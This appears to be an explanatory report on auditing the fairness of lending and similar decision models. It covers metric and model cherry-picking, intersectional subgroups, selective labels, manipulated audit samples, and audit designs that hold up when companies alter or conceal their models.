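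This comparison can show that the lender had a better option, but not that the lender knew about it. Training records are the most direct evidence of whether it knew. They can show which quantity the program was minimising or maximising, the sign and size of any penalty on the gap, and which group the objective favoured. They can also show which candidate models the lender compared and what it knew about their gaps when it chose one. A wrong sign could be a programming mistake, so the auditor would want to know whether anyone noticed the result and kept the model anyway. A search for the widest gap isn't proof of bad intent either, because auditors and careful lenders have good reasons to run one. The auditor has to find out whether the lender then used the resulting model.

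## How can a company's own fairness evidence mislead?

Few people outside a company see its training records or test its model, so most rely on the company's own report, which typically gives a fairness figure the company calculated itself. This figure can be correct and still mislead, because the company chose which measure to report, which groups to compare, which model to submit and which cases to test. Researchers use the word "fairwashing" for presenting an unfair model as fair. A careless but honest company can publish the same figures as a dishonest one, so the most useful safeguards work regardless of what the company intended.

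### The measure and the groups

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare fairness hacking with p-hacking, in which scientists try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. In intra-metric fairness hacking, someone keeps one fairness measure and adds or drops groups until the results suit them. In inter-metric fairness hacking, someone keeps one pair of groups and tries different measures.

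Intra-metric hacking takes advantage of chance differences between groups. Meding and Hagendorff simulated a model's decisions about 100 people and gave each person 1,000 random yes-or-no traits. The traits were unrelated to the decisions, but some still appeared to show bias. About 50 would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level. Someone could make the model look biased by reporting one of those traits, or fair by reporting one with no gap.

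The usual defence is to correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, which widens every confidence interval. Meding and Hagendorff tried it on data from the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. They trained a logistic regression to predict how much health care people used, then looked for gaps on 134 yes-or-no traits. The table gives the results for race in percentage points, and the sign shows only the direction of the difference.

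| Measure | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant before the correction. Afterwards only the demographic parity gap is, because the other two intervals include zero.

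The correction guards against false findings of bias, but it also widens the intervals, which helps a company that hopes to find nothing. Such a company could make a real racial gap look like noise by testing many traits that nobody had asked about. If the question was about race from the start, there is no reason to correct for 133 other traits. Meding and Hagendorff recommend using legal and ethical grounds to choose which groups to test before looking at the data, and labelling any later comparisons as exploratory.

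It also helps to require the company to show that the gap is within a limit, such as 5 points, because wide intervals then count against it. None of the six intervals in the table lies entirely within 5 points of zero, so the company could not claim to meet that limit on any of the three measures, with or without the correction. American courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is more than random variation. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) make a similar legal argument that companies claiming to be fair should face comparable scrutiny.

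Inter-metric hacking doesn't depend on chance, so neither a correction nor a larger sample removes it. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made a model 70 percentage points more accurate for one group than for the other. Several measures showed a significant bias, but three did not, including demographic parity, which a model can satisfy by approving equal shares of two groups even if it picks the right people in one and the wrong people in the other. In the health survey, 4 of 12 measures suggested bias against white people and 8 suggested bias against black people. Some of those gaps may be too small to mean much, but a company or a critic could find a figure to support either claim.

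The safeguard is to choose the fairness measure in advance and justify the choice. Meding and Hagendorff suggest borrowing pre-registration from science, where researchers file their plan with a neutral party before they collect or analyse data. They are less sure that companies should publish every measure, since the results will often contradict each other, but they note that a full list can expose hidden moral assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to name one main measure beforehand, publish the others too, and explain why they carry less weight.

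A registered plan also helps to distinguish error from deceit. If a company planned to report equal opportunity but reported demographic parity, it has to explain the change. Without a plan, a convenient choice of measure is weak evidence of deceit. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica compared defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe compared defendants with the same risk score. Each side's measure favoured its own conclusion, but both measures are defensible, and Meding and Hagendorff say that nobody can assert that either side chose its measure in bad faith.

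### The model

A company that has fixed its fairness measure and the groups it compares can still try many models and report the one that looks fairest. Black and colleagues call this d-hacking, short for discrimination-hacking, when the favourable result comes from one sample and may not hold on others. Held-out data don't prevent it if the company also uses them to choose between models, because the choice then favours models that scored well by chance, as it would with training data.

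Suppose a company tests 20 models, each with a true gap of 0.10, and the errors are independent with a standard error of 0.03 (roughly what 540 people per group would give). The best-looking model will typically measure about 1.87 standard errors too low, which gives a gap of about

0.10 − 1.87 × 0.03 ≈ 0.04

The effect grows with the number of models:

| Models compared | Smallest measured gap, on average | Chance that at least one measures below 0.05 |
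|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 99% |

The safeguard is to test the chosen model once, on a fresh sample of people. Its measured gap will again average 0.10, and the chance of measuring a gap below 0.05 will fall back to 5%.

Black and colleagues showed the effect with real data. They trained four kinds of model with Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They randomly split each data set into training and test cases ten times, retraining the models each time. The table shows the gaps on the test cases for Boston mortgage applications. The last column comes from the split in which logistic regression looked fairest.

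| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap in one split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

In German credit data, logistic regression was the least fair of the four models on average, by a factor of about two, with an average gap of 9.2 points. But in its best split, its gap fell to 0.8 points while the other models had gaps of 3.6 to 6.3 points, so it looked the fairest.

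A developer who publishes a fairness result from one flattering split may have run only that split, which is an honest mistake, or run all ten and reported only that one, which is misleading. The published number is the same in both cases, so Black and colleagues suggest requiring companies to record every analysis they ran before settling on a model. They also recommend averaging over several splits and reporting confidence intervals for fairness, as developers often do for accuracy.

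Where a regulator already oversees an industry, Black and colleagues propose that it test companies' models on a data set the companies have never seen. They cite research in which many models overfitted even to a hidden test set, so they recommend replacing the set regularly or using several.

Searching for a fairer model is still reasonable. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* measured each retrained model's gap on the full population, so the differences between models were real. Suppose the 20 models' true gaps also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.03 around an average of 0.10. If the true gaps and the errors both follow bell curves, the best-looking model will show a gap of about 0.02 but have a true gap of about 0.06, so half of the apparent improvement is real. The company should use that model and report its gap from a fresh sample.

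The same study gives developers a rule for when to stop searching. After each round of retraining, its algorithm estimates an upper bound on how much another attempt is likely to help, and stops when the bound falls below a threshold the user sets. A company that follows such a rule can show why it stopped when it did.

Results on existing data can mislead a company's critics as well as the company. Laufer and colleagues argue that a plaintiff can almost always find some model that appears to outperform the firm's on existing data. They would count a model as a less discriminatory alternative only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Held-out data are the normal way to judge this. Where none exist, Laufer and colleagues suggest that a court compare the proposed model's complexity with the original's,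 because simpler models tend to generalise better to new cases.

### Combinations of groups

The model that approves only black men and white women, which looks fair by race and by sex, is an extreme example. A milder version could easily go unnoticed. If the four groups are equally large and a lender approves 60% of black men and white women but 40% of black women and white men, the approval gaps by race and by sex are both zero, yet the approval rate for black women is 20 points lower than for black men.

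This can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. A developer who constrains the gaps by race and by sex separately has not limited the gaps between combinations of race and sex.

Their auditing method turns the search for a badly treated subgroup into a prediction problem. The auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from people's protected traits alone. If the second model can pick out people whom the first tends to refuse, those people form a subgroup with a low selection rate. Kearns and colleagues then score the subgroup:

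unfairness = subgroup's share of the population × difference between its selection rate and the overall rate

In the extreme example, black women make up a quarter of the population and have a selection rate of 0, against 50% overall, so the score is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. Multiplying by the subgroup's share stops tiny subgroups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the audit. But it can also make the audit miss serious harm to a small group. If a model refused everyone in a group that made up 1% of the population, the score would be only 0.005.

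The main obstacle is computing time rather than data, since the number of people needed to estimate all the scores grows only in proportion to the number of traits. In the worst case, the search is hard even for simple kinds of subgroup, because it is equivalent to an intractable learning problem. Because of this equivalence, an auditor can often succeed with ordinary learning methods, which work well on real data but come with no guarantee.

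A failed search is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Once an auditor has found a badly treated subgroup, anyone can check the finding by counting decisions in a fresh sample. If the auditor finds nothing, a better search might still find such a subgroup. A company that says it found no unfair subgroup should also say which traits it combined and how it searched.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on data about 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected attributes such as racial make-up and the average income of each racial group. The model predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. In each round, an auditing program looked for the subgroup with the most unusual rate of false alarms, and a learning program then adjusted the model. The resulting models ranged from one with 12% error and an unfairness score of 0.025 to one with 21% error and a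 score of zero. Always predicting low crime would give about 30% error.

A score of 0.025 can hide a false alarm rate 25 percentage points from the overall rate in a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data. Kearns and colleagues also trained the model and measured its fairness on the same communities, so their experiment shows that the search works but doesn't test how well the fairness would carry over to new cases.

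The auditor has to decide in advance what kinds of subgroup to consider. Otherwise, the auditor could find any imperfect model unfair by defining a subgroup as the people the model got wrong.

### The cases

Lenders have an innocent reason to test on unrepresentative cases, because tests that need loan outcomes tend to leave out applicants they did not fund. Suppose a lender funds 90% of low-risk applicants and 10% of high-risk ones.

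| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk applicants (2% would default) | 700 | 400 |
| High-risk applicants (20% would default) | 300 | 600 |
| Average risk, all applicants | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| Average risk, funded applicants only | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The gap in average risk between the groups is 5.4 points among all applicants but only 1.8 points among those the lender funded, because the lender has already turned away most of the applicants who accounted for the difference.

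Coston and colleagues studied the problem with 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers compared predicted risk for applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged areas with that for everyone else. Nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults for everyone, using patterns in the real applications. They could then run each test on all the applicants and again on only the funded ones. Testing only funded applicants understated the disparity for every method they tried. It also made some models look better at predicting default than they were.

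The researchers' remedy is to estimate the outcomes missing for unfunded applicants. A model trained on funded applicants predicts how likely each of the others would have been to default, and the auditor uses these predictions in place of the missing outcomes. This works only if the recorded information accounts for any link between funding and repayment, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. The first condition could fail if a loan officer relied on an unrecorded impression from an interview. It held automatically in the experiment because the researchers generated both the decisions and the defaults from the recorded information, so real lending records would be a harder test of the method.

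Calculating the demographic parity gap doesn't require repayment records, so missing records don't justify leaving out refused applicants. For comparisons that need outcomes, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a fairer alternative to a given model exists. Its definition of an alternative is stricter than that of Laufer and colleagues, who look at overall accuracy. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects.

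A company's fairness test can also mislead if the model is used somewhere other than where it was tested. Black and colleagues trained and tested four models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap between men and women under logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest had looked fairest, with a gap of 1.0 point, but its gap grew to 5.9, and the support vector machine then had a smaller one. When they trained models on Californian income data and applied them in Tennessee, all four gaps widened again. A company may have tested in only one place because it had no other data, or because it expected worse results elsewhere. In either case, the remedy is to test on people from every place where the model will be used. Black and colleagues suggest that firms selling models to many customers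 give them a simple tool to run this test on their own data.

A company that sends an auditor only part of its data can also select a part that makes the model look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, could detect this with access to the full data. Most of the paper's tests draw many random samples, each the same size as the company's, and measure how far each one differs from the full data. The authority treats the company's sample as suspect if it differs more than about 95% of the random ones do.

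They ran seven tests on altered samples from seven data sets. Each sample contained 10% or 20% of its full data set. They measured fairness as the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one, and aimed for the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The table shows the highest ratio that any altered sample reached while passing all seven tests.

| What the model predicted | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
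|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult data set) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the first four rows, no undetected sample came close to 0.8, but the tests failed in the other three. For the newer income data and travel time, the true ratio was already near the threshold, so a small alteration was enough. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases had the outcome counted as favourable, so changing a few records had a large effect on the ratio. Doubling the sample made deception harder in every data set, and Lafargue and colleagues consider sample size the most effective protection. They also recommend combining tests, because some alterations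 that passed one kind of test were easy to detect with another.

Photographs were harder to check. For models with a true ratio of about 0.35 on the CelebA images, altered samples containing 10% of the data often passed with a ratio of 0.95 or more. When the samples contained 20% of the data, all those that went undetected had ratios below 0.7.

An authority with the full data can also calculate the true ratio itself, which is a more direct test of the model's fairness. The distribution tests check whether the company's sample was representative, and failing one does not prove fraud. If each of seven independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest random sample will fail at least one about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but an honest company could also fail by sending only its most recent records or those from a single branch. The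 authority can ask how the company drew the sample and request another. It is better, as Lafargue and colleagues advise, not to let the company choose the sample. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by drawing cases at random from the complete records.

Simplified explanations, such as a short list of rules that matches most of a model's decisions, can also make an unfair model look fair. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap between groups from the model's actual decisions, including those the rules don't match.

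## Does an audit still hold if the model is changed afterwards?

An auditor who draws cases at random and counts the model's actual decisions gets an unbiased measurement, but only of the model in use at the time. Companies often replace their models, usually for ordinary reasons. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the example of a lender that retrains its credit model six months after the model passed an audit at launch. Overall accuracy, which the lender tracks, holds steady, but the demographic parity gap grows past the limit that would have blocked the launch. Nobody notices the change because the gap is no longer being measured.

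A company could also widen the gap on purpose after the audit. The auditor has seen decisions only for the people in a limited audit set, and many different models make the same decisions about those people. If the company switches to one of these models that has a wider gap overall, repeating the audit on the same people will produce the same decisions as before.

### What a manipulation-proof audit guarantees

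Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, set a standard for audits that takes this into account. They assume that the auditor knows the make-up of the population and the family of models the company uses, such as all linear models. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model in that family, as long as the new model gives the same answers on the audit set. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if its estimate satisfies

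|gap of the model − estimate| ≤ ε

for every model in the family that agrees with the answers the auditor saw. An ordinary audit only has to be right about one model.

A random sample can measure the gap well and still fail this standard. In Yan and Zhang's example, with numbers filled in, one group has 800 members, and the auditor asks for the model's decisions on 400 of them, chosen at random. The model family consists of every model that refuses everyone in the other group, whatever it decides about these 800 people. Suppose the company's model refuses all 800. The auditor correctly measures a gap of zero. The company then switches to a model that refuses the 400 audited people and approves the other 400. The gap is now 0.50, although the new model gives the same answers the auditor recorded.

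### Narrowing the range of possible gaps

Yan and Zhang's method keeps track of every model in the family that agrees with the answers so far. The auditor computes the smallest and largest gaps among these models. While these two gaps are more than 2ε apart, the auditor keeps asking about new cases and discarding the models that would have answered differently. Once the two gaps are within 2ε of each other, the auditor stops and reports their midpoint, which is within ε of every gap still possible.

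In this invented example, a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches a single cut-off, which the auditor doesn't know. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in one group and from 0 to 80 in the other. The auditor wants an estimate accurate to within 0.025.

| Score the auditor asks about | Answer | Possible cut-offs | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
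| 60 | Approved | 0 to 60 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 20 | Refused | 20 to 60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 40 | Approved | 20 to 40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

After three answers, the auditor can report a gap of 0.075. That estimate stays within 0.025 of the true gap if the lender moves the cut-off anywhere between 20 and 40. An auditor who compared selection rates in a random sample would need about 2,700 people per group for the same margin of error. Three answers are enough only because the auditor knows that the model is a single cut-off.

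With more complicated model families, the auditor must search for the two extremes. The search for the largest gap is a reversed constraint in which agreement on the audited cases replaces the loss tolerance. In their experiments, Yan and Zhang ran this search as a training problem with weighted cases, much as in the method of Agarwal and colleagues.

Ideally, the auditor would always ask the question that leaves the fewest further questions in the worst case. Yan and Zhang prove that no other deterministic strategy has a better worst case, but that even estimating the number of questions needed is computationally intractable. In their practical version, the auditor starts with a guess at the company's model, then picks a small set of cases such that any model matching the guess on all of them must have nearly the same gap. If the company's answers match the guess, the audit is finished.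 Otherwise, the auditor uses the mismatch to improve the guess and tries again.

They tested this version on logistic regressions trained on the COMPAS data and on student records, asking each model between 20 and 120 questions. For every number of questions tested, it left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or a standard method for learning a model from chosen questions. The methods differed less consistently in how accurately they estimated the current model's gap.

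The guarantee can require auditing many more people. Suppose a group has 10,000 members, the model family allows any combination of decisions about them, and the auditor will accept an error of up to 0.25. A random sample of about two dozen people would measure the current gap to within that error nine times out of ten, but a manipulation-proof audit would have to cover at least 5,000.

### Models that can fit anything

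That last example is the general rule for very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a family of models can fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. The range of gaps that remains possible after the audit is

2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

Before the audit, the gap can be anywhere from −1, when the model approves all of group B and none of group A, to +1, when it does the opposite, which is a range of 2. Auditing a tenth of each group reduces the range to 1.8.

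If a model family can fit any combination of decisions, the auditor learns nothing about anyone else from the answer about one person. It therefore makes no difference which members of a group the auditor picks, but the number from each group matters. In the bank example, with 1,000 people in group A and 400 in group B, asking 200 questions about group A would narrow the range to 1.8, while asking them about group B would narrow it to 1.5. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the company uses is in the same position, because they can't rule out any combination of decisions.

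Few real models can memorise a whole population, so Godinot and colleagues also studied a toy model that stores decisions about a limited number of people and refuses everyone else. In a population of 1,000, when the model could store 500 decisions, even the best choice of 300 people to audit left a range of about 1. When the model could store more than about 700 decisions and the auditor asked about 100 people, the best choice of people did no better than a random one.

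They then measured the range for four common kinds of model: linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried 500 combinations of settings on three data sets and audited a random 10% of each. They also measured each combination's capacity, meaning how well it could fit random labels.

The range of possible gaps grew with model capacity. In the census income data and the student data, it reached almost 2 for the most flexible models, so the audit had ruled out almost nothing. The effect was weaker in the COMPAS data, where no model had a capacity above 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1. With linear models and perceptrons, the gap could change little in the two larger data sets. In the student data, which had only 395 records, even these simple models could fit much of the data they were given.

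The settings that predicted best on new cases mostly had low capacity. For the census and COMPAS data, they left a range close to zero, so a company that chooses its model for accuracy will often end up with one that is easy to audit. But a company that wanted a hard-to-audit model could switch to the settings with the widest range, which in most cases lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

That figure compares the most accurate model available under each group of settings. The model with the widest gap under the same settings could be far less accurate, and Godinot and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a company can adopt a flexible kind of model while losing little accuracy, but not that it can use the flexibility to widen the gap without losing much more. An auditor can still reasonably ask why a company needs a very flexible model when a simpler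 one predicts as well.

### How far the gap can rise after a limited audit

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a limited audit must leave open. If the company can use any model that agrees with the audited answers, it can always raise the demographic parity gap by at least

(N − B) / s_max

or by zero if B is larger than N. B is the audit budget, the number of people whose decisions the auditor checks. The size of the larger group is s_max. N is the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap, which means everyone the model refused in the favoured group and everyone it approved in the protected group.

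Take two groups of 1,000 people, with selection rates of 0.50 in the favoured group and 0.45 in the protected group. The model refused 500 people in the first group and approved 450 in the second, so N is 950. If the auditor checks 200 people, the gap can rise by

(950 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.75

from 0.05 to 0.80. When the groups are the same size, the bound is exact, and the starting gap cancels out. The company can reach a gap of 1 − B/s_max, here 0.80, whatever the selection rates were at the audit.

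The bound assumes that the auditor asks only about people whose decisions the company would want to change. About half the questions in a random audit set are wasted on people whose decisions already favour the wider gap. The table compares the two for an audit of 2,000 people, with equal numbers from each group in the random set.

| People audited | Possible rise, best audit set | Possible rise, random audit set (average) |
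|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 1,900 | 0 | 0.05 |

The best audit set for blocking changes can't be used to measure the gap, because it contains only refusals from the favoured group and only approvals from the protected group. The protected group therefore appears to be 100 percentage points ahead. Verma and colleagues derived a second bound for an audit set that must also estimate the current gap to within a tolerance. With 100 people from each group and a tolerance of 0.05, the possible rise in the gap in the example is at least 0.84, almost as much as with a random set. An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between measuring the current gap and limiting how much it could rise after the audit.

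### Why real models fall short of the bound

The theorem does not take accuracy into account. To reach a gap of 0.80, the company in the example would have to change 750 of its 2,000 decisions. If the original model was right about 82% of all the people and 82% of those 750, these changes would raise its error rate from 18% to about 42%. A lender would lose a great deal of money with such a model, and any check of its accuracy would expose the change.

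The gap can grow much less under a loss tolerance. If the company will accept one more percentage point of error, it can make 20 more errors among the 2,000 people. Changing the decision about a borderline applicant, with a 55% or 45% chance of repaying, adds 0.1 expected errors. The company could therefore change up to 200 such decisions and raise the gap by 0.20, if there were enough borderline applicants outside the audit set. That would still be a serious disparity, but it is about a quarter of what the theorem permits.

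The type of model a company uses also limits how much it can widen the gap between groups after an audit. Verma and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on student data, and logistic regressions on COMPAS and German credit data. For each audit set, they searched for the model that had the widest gap while still giving the audited answers. The gaps they found were substantially smaller than the theorem allows. On COMPAS, the gap could grow very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people.

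Choosing people close to the model's boundary between approval and refusal kept the gap smaller than random selection did, and the advantage was larger for neural networks than for logistic regression. In these experiments, a company that began with a more biased model generally ended with a wider gap, whereas in the theorem the starting gap made no difference.

These results are reassuring about simple models, but they don't extend to all models in use. The search may have missed the widest gap, particularly for neural networks, and Godinot and colleagues found that tree-based models allowed an almost unlimited range of gaps in the census data. An auditor who knows the company's model family can run the same search and report the result alongside the measured gap. The auditor could also get a more realistic range by excluding models that are too inaccurate for the company to use.

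Both bounds also assume that the company knows which people the auditor checked. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the audit set inside a larger pool of cases that the company must answer.

### Leaving room for honest updates

A strict manipulation-proof audit can also prevent a company from changing its model for good reasons. Ajarra and Basu (2026) call Yan and Zhang's condition "overly restrictive" in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*. If the audit set is large enough to determine the model, a company that must keep every audited answer can change almost nothing. A thorough audit can take several months, and a lender may need to respond to a market change before it ends.

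In Ajarra and Basu's alternative, the company declares the class of models it may want to switch to, and the auditor identifies which of them have the same gap as the current model. The company can then change individual decisions as long as its new model is one of these. The auditor can do this for any finite class of models, but not for every infinite one. The method also depends on the company declaring its plans truthfully.

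A second work by the same researchers, published in September 2026, changes the questions instead. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, the auditor asks about two people at a time, one from each group, and the company reveals only the difference between the two decisions:

| Person from group A | Person from group B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | +1 |
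| Approved | Approved | 0 |
| Refused | Refused | 0 |
| Refused | Approved | −1 |

The average answer over random pairs is the demographic parity gap. An answer of 0 does not show whether the model approved both people or refused both, so the auditor learns less that could help someone copy the model. Ajarra and Basu's method skips any pair whose answer follows from earlier answers, so it needs fewer questions.

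Requiring a company to preserve its paired answers would also allow more model updates than requiring it to preserve each decision. For example, if the company switches both decisions in a pair from refusal to approval, the answer stays at 0 and the pair's contribution to the gap doesn't change. Requiring it to preserve paired answers would not restrict what it does with people outside the audited pairs.

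Ajarra and Basu also tested paired questions against a company that falsifies some of its answers. For each pair, the auditor asks about several similar pairs and takes the most common answer. This works if the company falsifies fewer than half of the answers and similar pairs usually have the same true answer. In tests with a linear model on the COMPAS data, where each answer had a 40% chance of being falsified, the average error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. An auditor who tried to reconstruct the whole model had no error when the answers were honest, but an error of 0.074 under the same attack. These tests cover false answers during an audit, but the method doesn't protect against a company that answers honestly and changes the model later.

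### What repeat audits and monitoring add

A single audit can limit later changes only through the answers it has already collected. A repeat audit on fresh people measures the new model directly, and the auditor doesn't need to know what family the model comes from. Large changes are the easiest to detect. If the company in the earlier example raised its gap to 0.80, a new sample of ten people from each group would usually reveal it. If it raised the gap by only 0.20, giving selection rates of 0.60 and 0.35, the auditor would need about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that even an audit that can keep sampling is often inconclusive near the limit, so small changes would remain hard to find.

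In a repeat audit, testing new people matters more than retesting the old ones. Retesting the original audit set can catch a company that changed its decisions about those people, but a company that changed its model and kept those decisions would pass every time. Ceross and Zhu (2026) likewise warn in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that two different models can agree on a whole audit sample. To establish that nothing has changed, the auditor needs the company's records of its models.

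A wider gap at a repeat audit may come from a change in the applicants rather than in the model. Ceross and Zhu study a comparison that separates these two causes. The auditor keeps a frozen copy of the original model and, in each period, runs it and the updated model on the same new people. Any difference between the two models' gaps then comes from the update.

This comparison can mislead if the auditor records the size of each gap but not its direction. In one example, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, the original model will appear by chance to favour one group or the other, by about 2 points on average. The expected rise is therefore only 3.05 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the results cluster more tightly around 3.05, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong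 figure. Keeping the sign avoids this error because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor worried about one protected group should therefore always subtract its rate from the other group's.

How the auditor calculates the confidence interval can also change the verdict. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of models whose true gaps they knew, with 1,250 people in each period, and looked for changes of more than half a percentage point. With one standard method, 78 verdicts were correct, 3 were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. With another standard method and the same data, 376 were correct and 43 were wrong, including 13 verdicts that the gap had shrunk when it had not. A company that could choose the method after seeing the results could pick the one that cleared its update. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's rates separately, since an update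 can narrow the gap by making the model worse for the group that was doing better.

If a company switches to a model with a wider gap the day after an annual audit, applicants may face that gap for a year. Continuous monitoring detects such changes sooner by comparing selection rates as decisions arrive, and the betting test of Chugg and colleagues suits this purpose. If a lender decides on 50 people from each group every week, the test with a well-chosen bet would typically detect a gap as wide as model C's in about two weeks.

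Monitoring also covers the people an audit leaves out. A company can keep its answers about 200 audited people the same and change its decisions about everyone else, but it can't widen the gap among its applicants without changing the selection rates that the monitor measures. This protection depends on the monitor receiving a complete record of the decisions applicants actually get. Verma and colleagues leave repeated audits and monitoring to future work, so their bound has no equivalent for a company that expects to be checked again.

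## How can an auditor check that it is seeing the real model?

A company could use one model to answer a monitor or auditor and another to answer the public. Asking more questions through the same channel would not expose this, because the auditor would only measure the substitute model more precisely. The auditor needs information that the company doesn't control, such as the true outcomes of the test cases or the decisions that real customers received.

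### Reference cases that only the auditor knows

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who has privately collected cases with known outcomes. For a lender, these could be past borrowers whose repayment the auditor has confirmed independently. The auditor sends the company the cases without the outcomes, then checks whether the answers are fair, with a demographic parity gap close to zero, and plausible, with an error rate below a set threshold. Answers that are fair but much less accurate than a competent model's suggest that the company uses a different model for its customers.

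The check works because a decent model is mostly right, so changing its answers to close a gap usually adds errors. Suppose a model approves 60% of 500 people in one group and 40% of 500 in the other, and is wrong on 15% of the 1,000. Closing the gap requires changing 100 answers. If 85 of those were right before and 15 were wrong, the error rate rises from 15% to 22%. An auditor would notice this with an error threshold of 20%, but not with one of 25%.

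The check fails if the company knows the auditor's reference data. Many different sets of answers have no gap, so a company that knew the recorded outcomes could pick a set with few enough errors to pass both tests, whatever its real model did. The auditor therefore can't use a public data set. The same problem arises with anything else the auditor relies on that the company also knows. For example, the manipulation-proof audits of Yan and Zhang require the auditor to know the company's family of models, and the company could answer from a fair model in that family.

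Even with private data, the chance of detection depends on how much the groups' rates of good outcomes differ in that data. If the rates are the same, equalising the selection rates takes the answers no further from the recorded outcomes, and the theory predicts no chance of detection. In the bank's records, 60% of group A and 50% of group B repaid, so any answers with equal selection rates must contradict at least 40 of the 1,400 outcomes, or 2.9%. With an error threshold of exactly 2.9%, the theory predicts certain detection.

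But the threshold must also allow for an honest model's mistakes, and the bank's own model is wrong about 12% of its borrowers. A threshold that high also allows many sets of answers that show no gap. The auditor can calculate the chance of detection in advance from the ratio of these two numbers and the number of cases. Lacking better information, the calculation treats every model within the threshold as equally likely, so it is only a rough guide to real companies.

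Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the error rate of the best models available for the task. An auditor could then accuse an honest company whose model is merely poor. The threshold could also count against a company that deliberately narrowed the gap between groups, if the recorded outcomes were biased and the company's fairer decisions differed from them. The researchers avoid both problems in the theory by assuming that an honest company's model always falls within the threshold.

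### How much a company could still conceal

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such audits on two kinds of data. They trained gradient-boosted trees and logistic regressions on census records from Minnesota to predict who was employed, and measured the gap between white people and everyone else. They also trained a small neural network on the CelebA photographs to predict traits such as "smiling", and measured the gap between men and women.

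Across these tasks, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points before the auditor detected it, which was nearly the whole gap in most cases. When the researchers increased the number of reference cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero on the "smiling" task. It stayed above zero on the other photograph task and with both employment models.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each task is. It is usually clear whether someone in a photograph is smiling, so good models all have similar accuracy and the auditor can set a tight threshold. Employment is much harder to predict from a few census answers, so even an unmanipulated model makes many mistakes, and extra mistakes are harder to notice. Most decisions about credit or jobs probably resemble the employment task more than the smiling task. The researchers also remark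 that ordinary methods for repairing an unfair model can help with this kind of concealment, so those methods, like fairness constraints, are dual-use.

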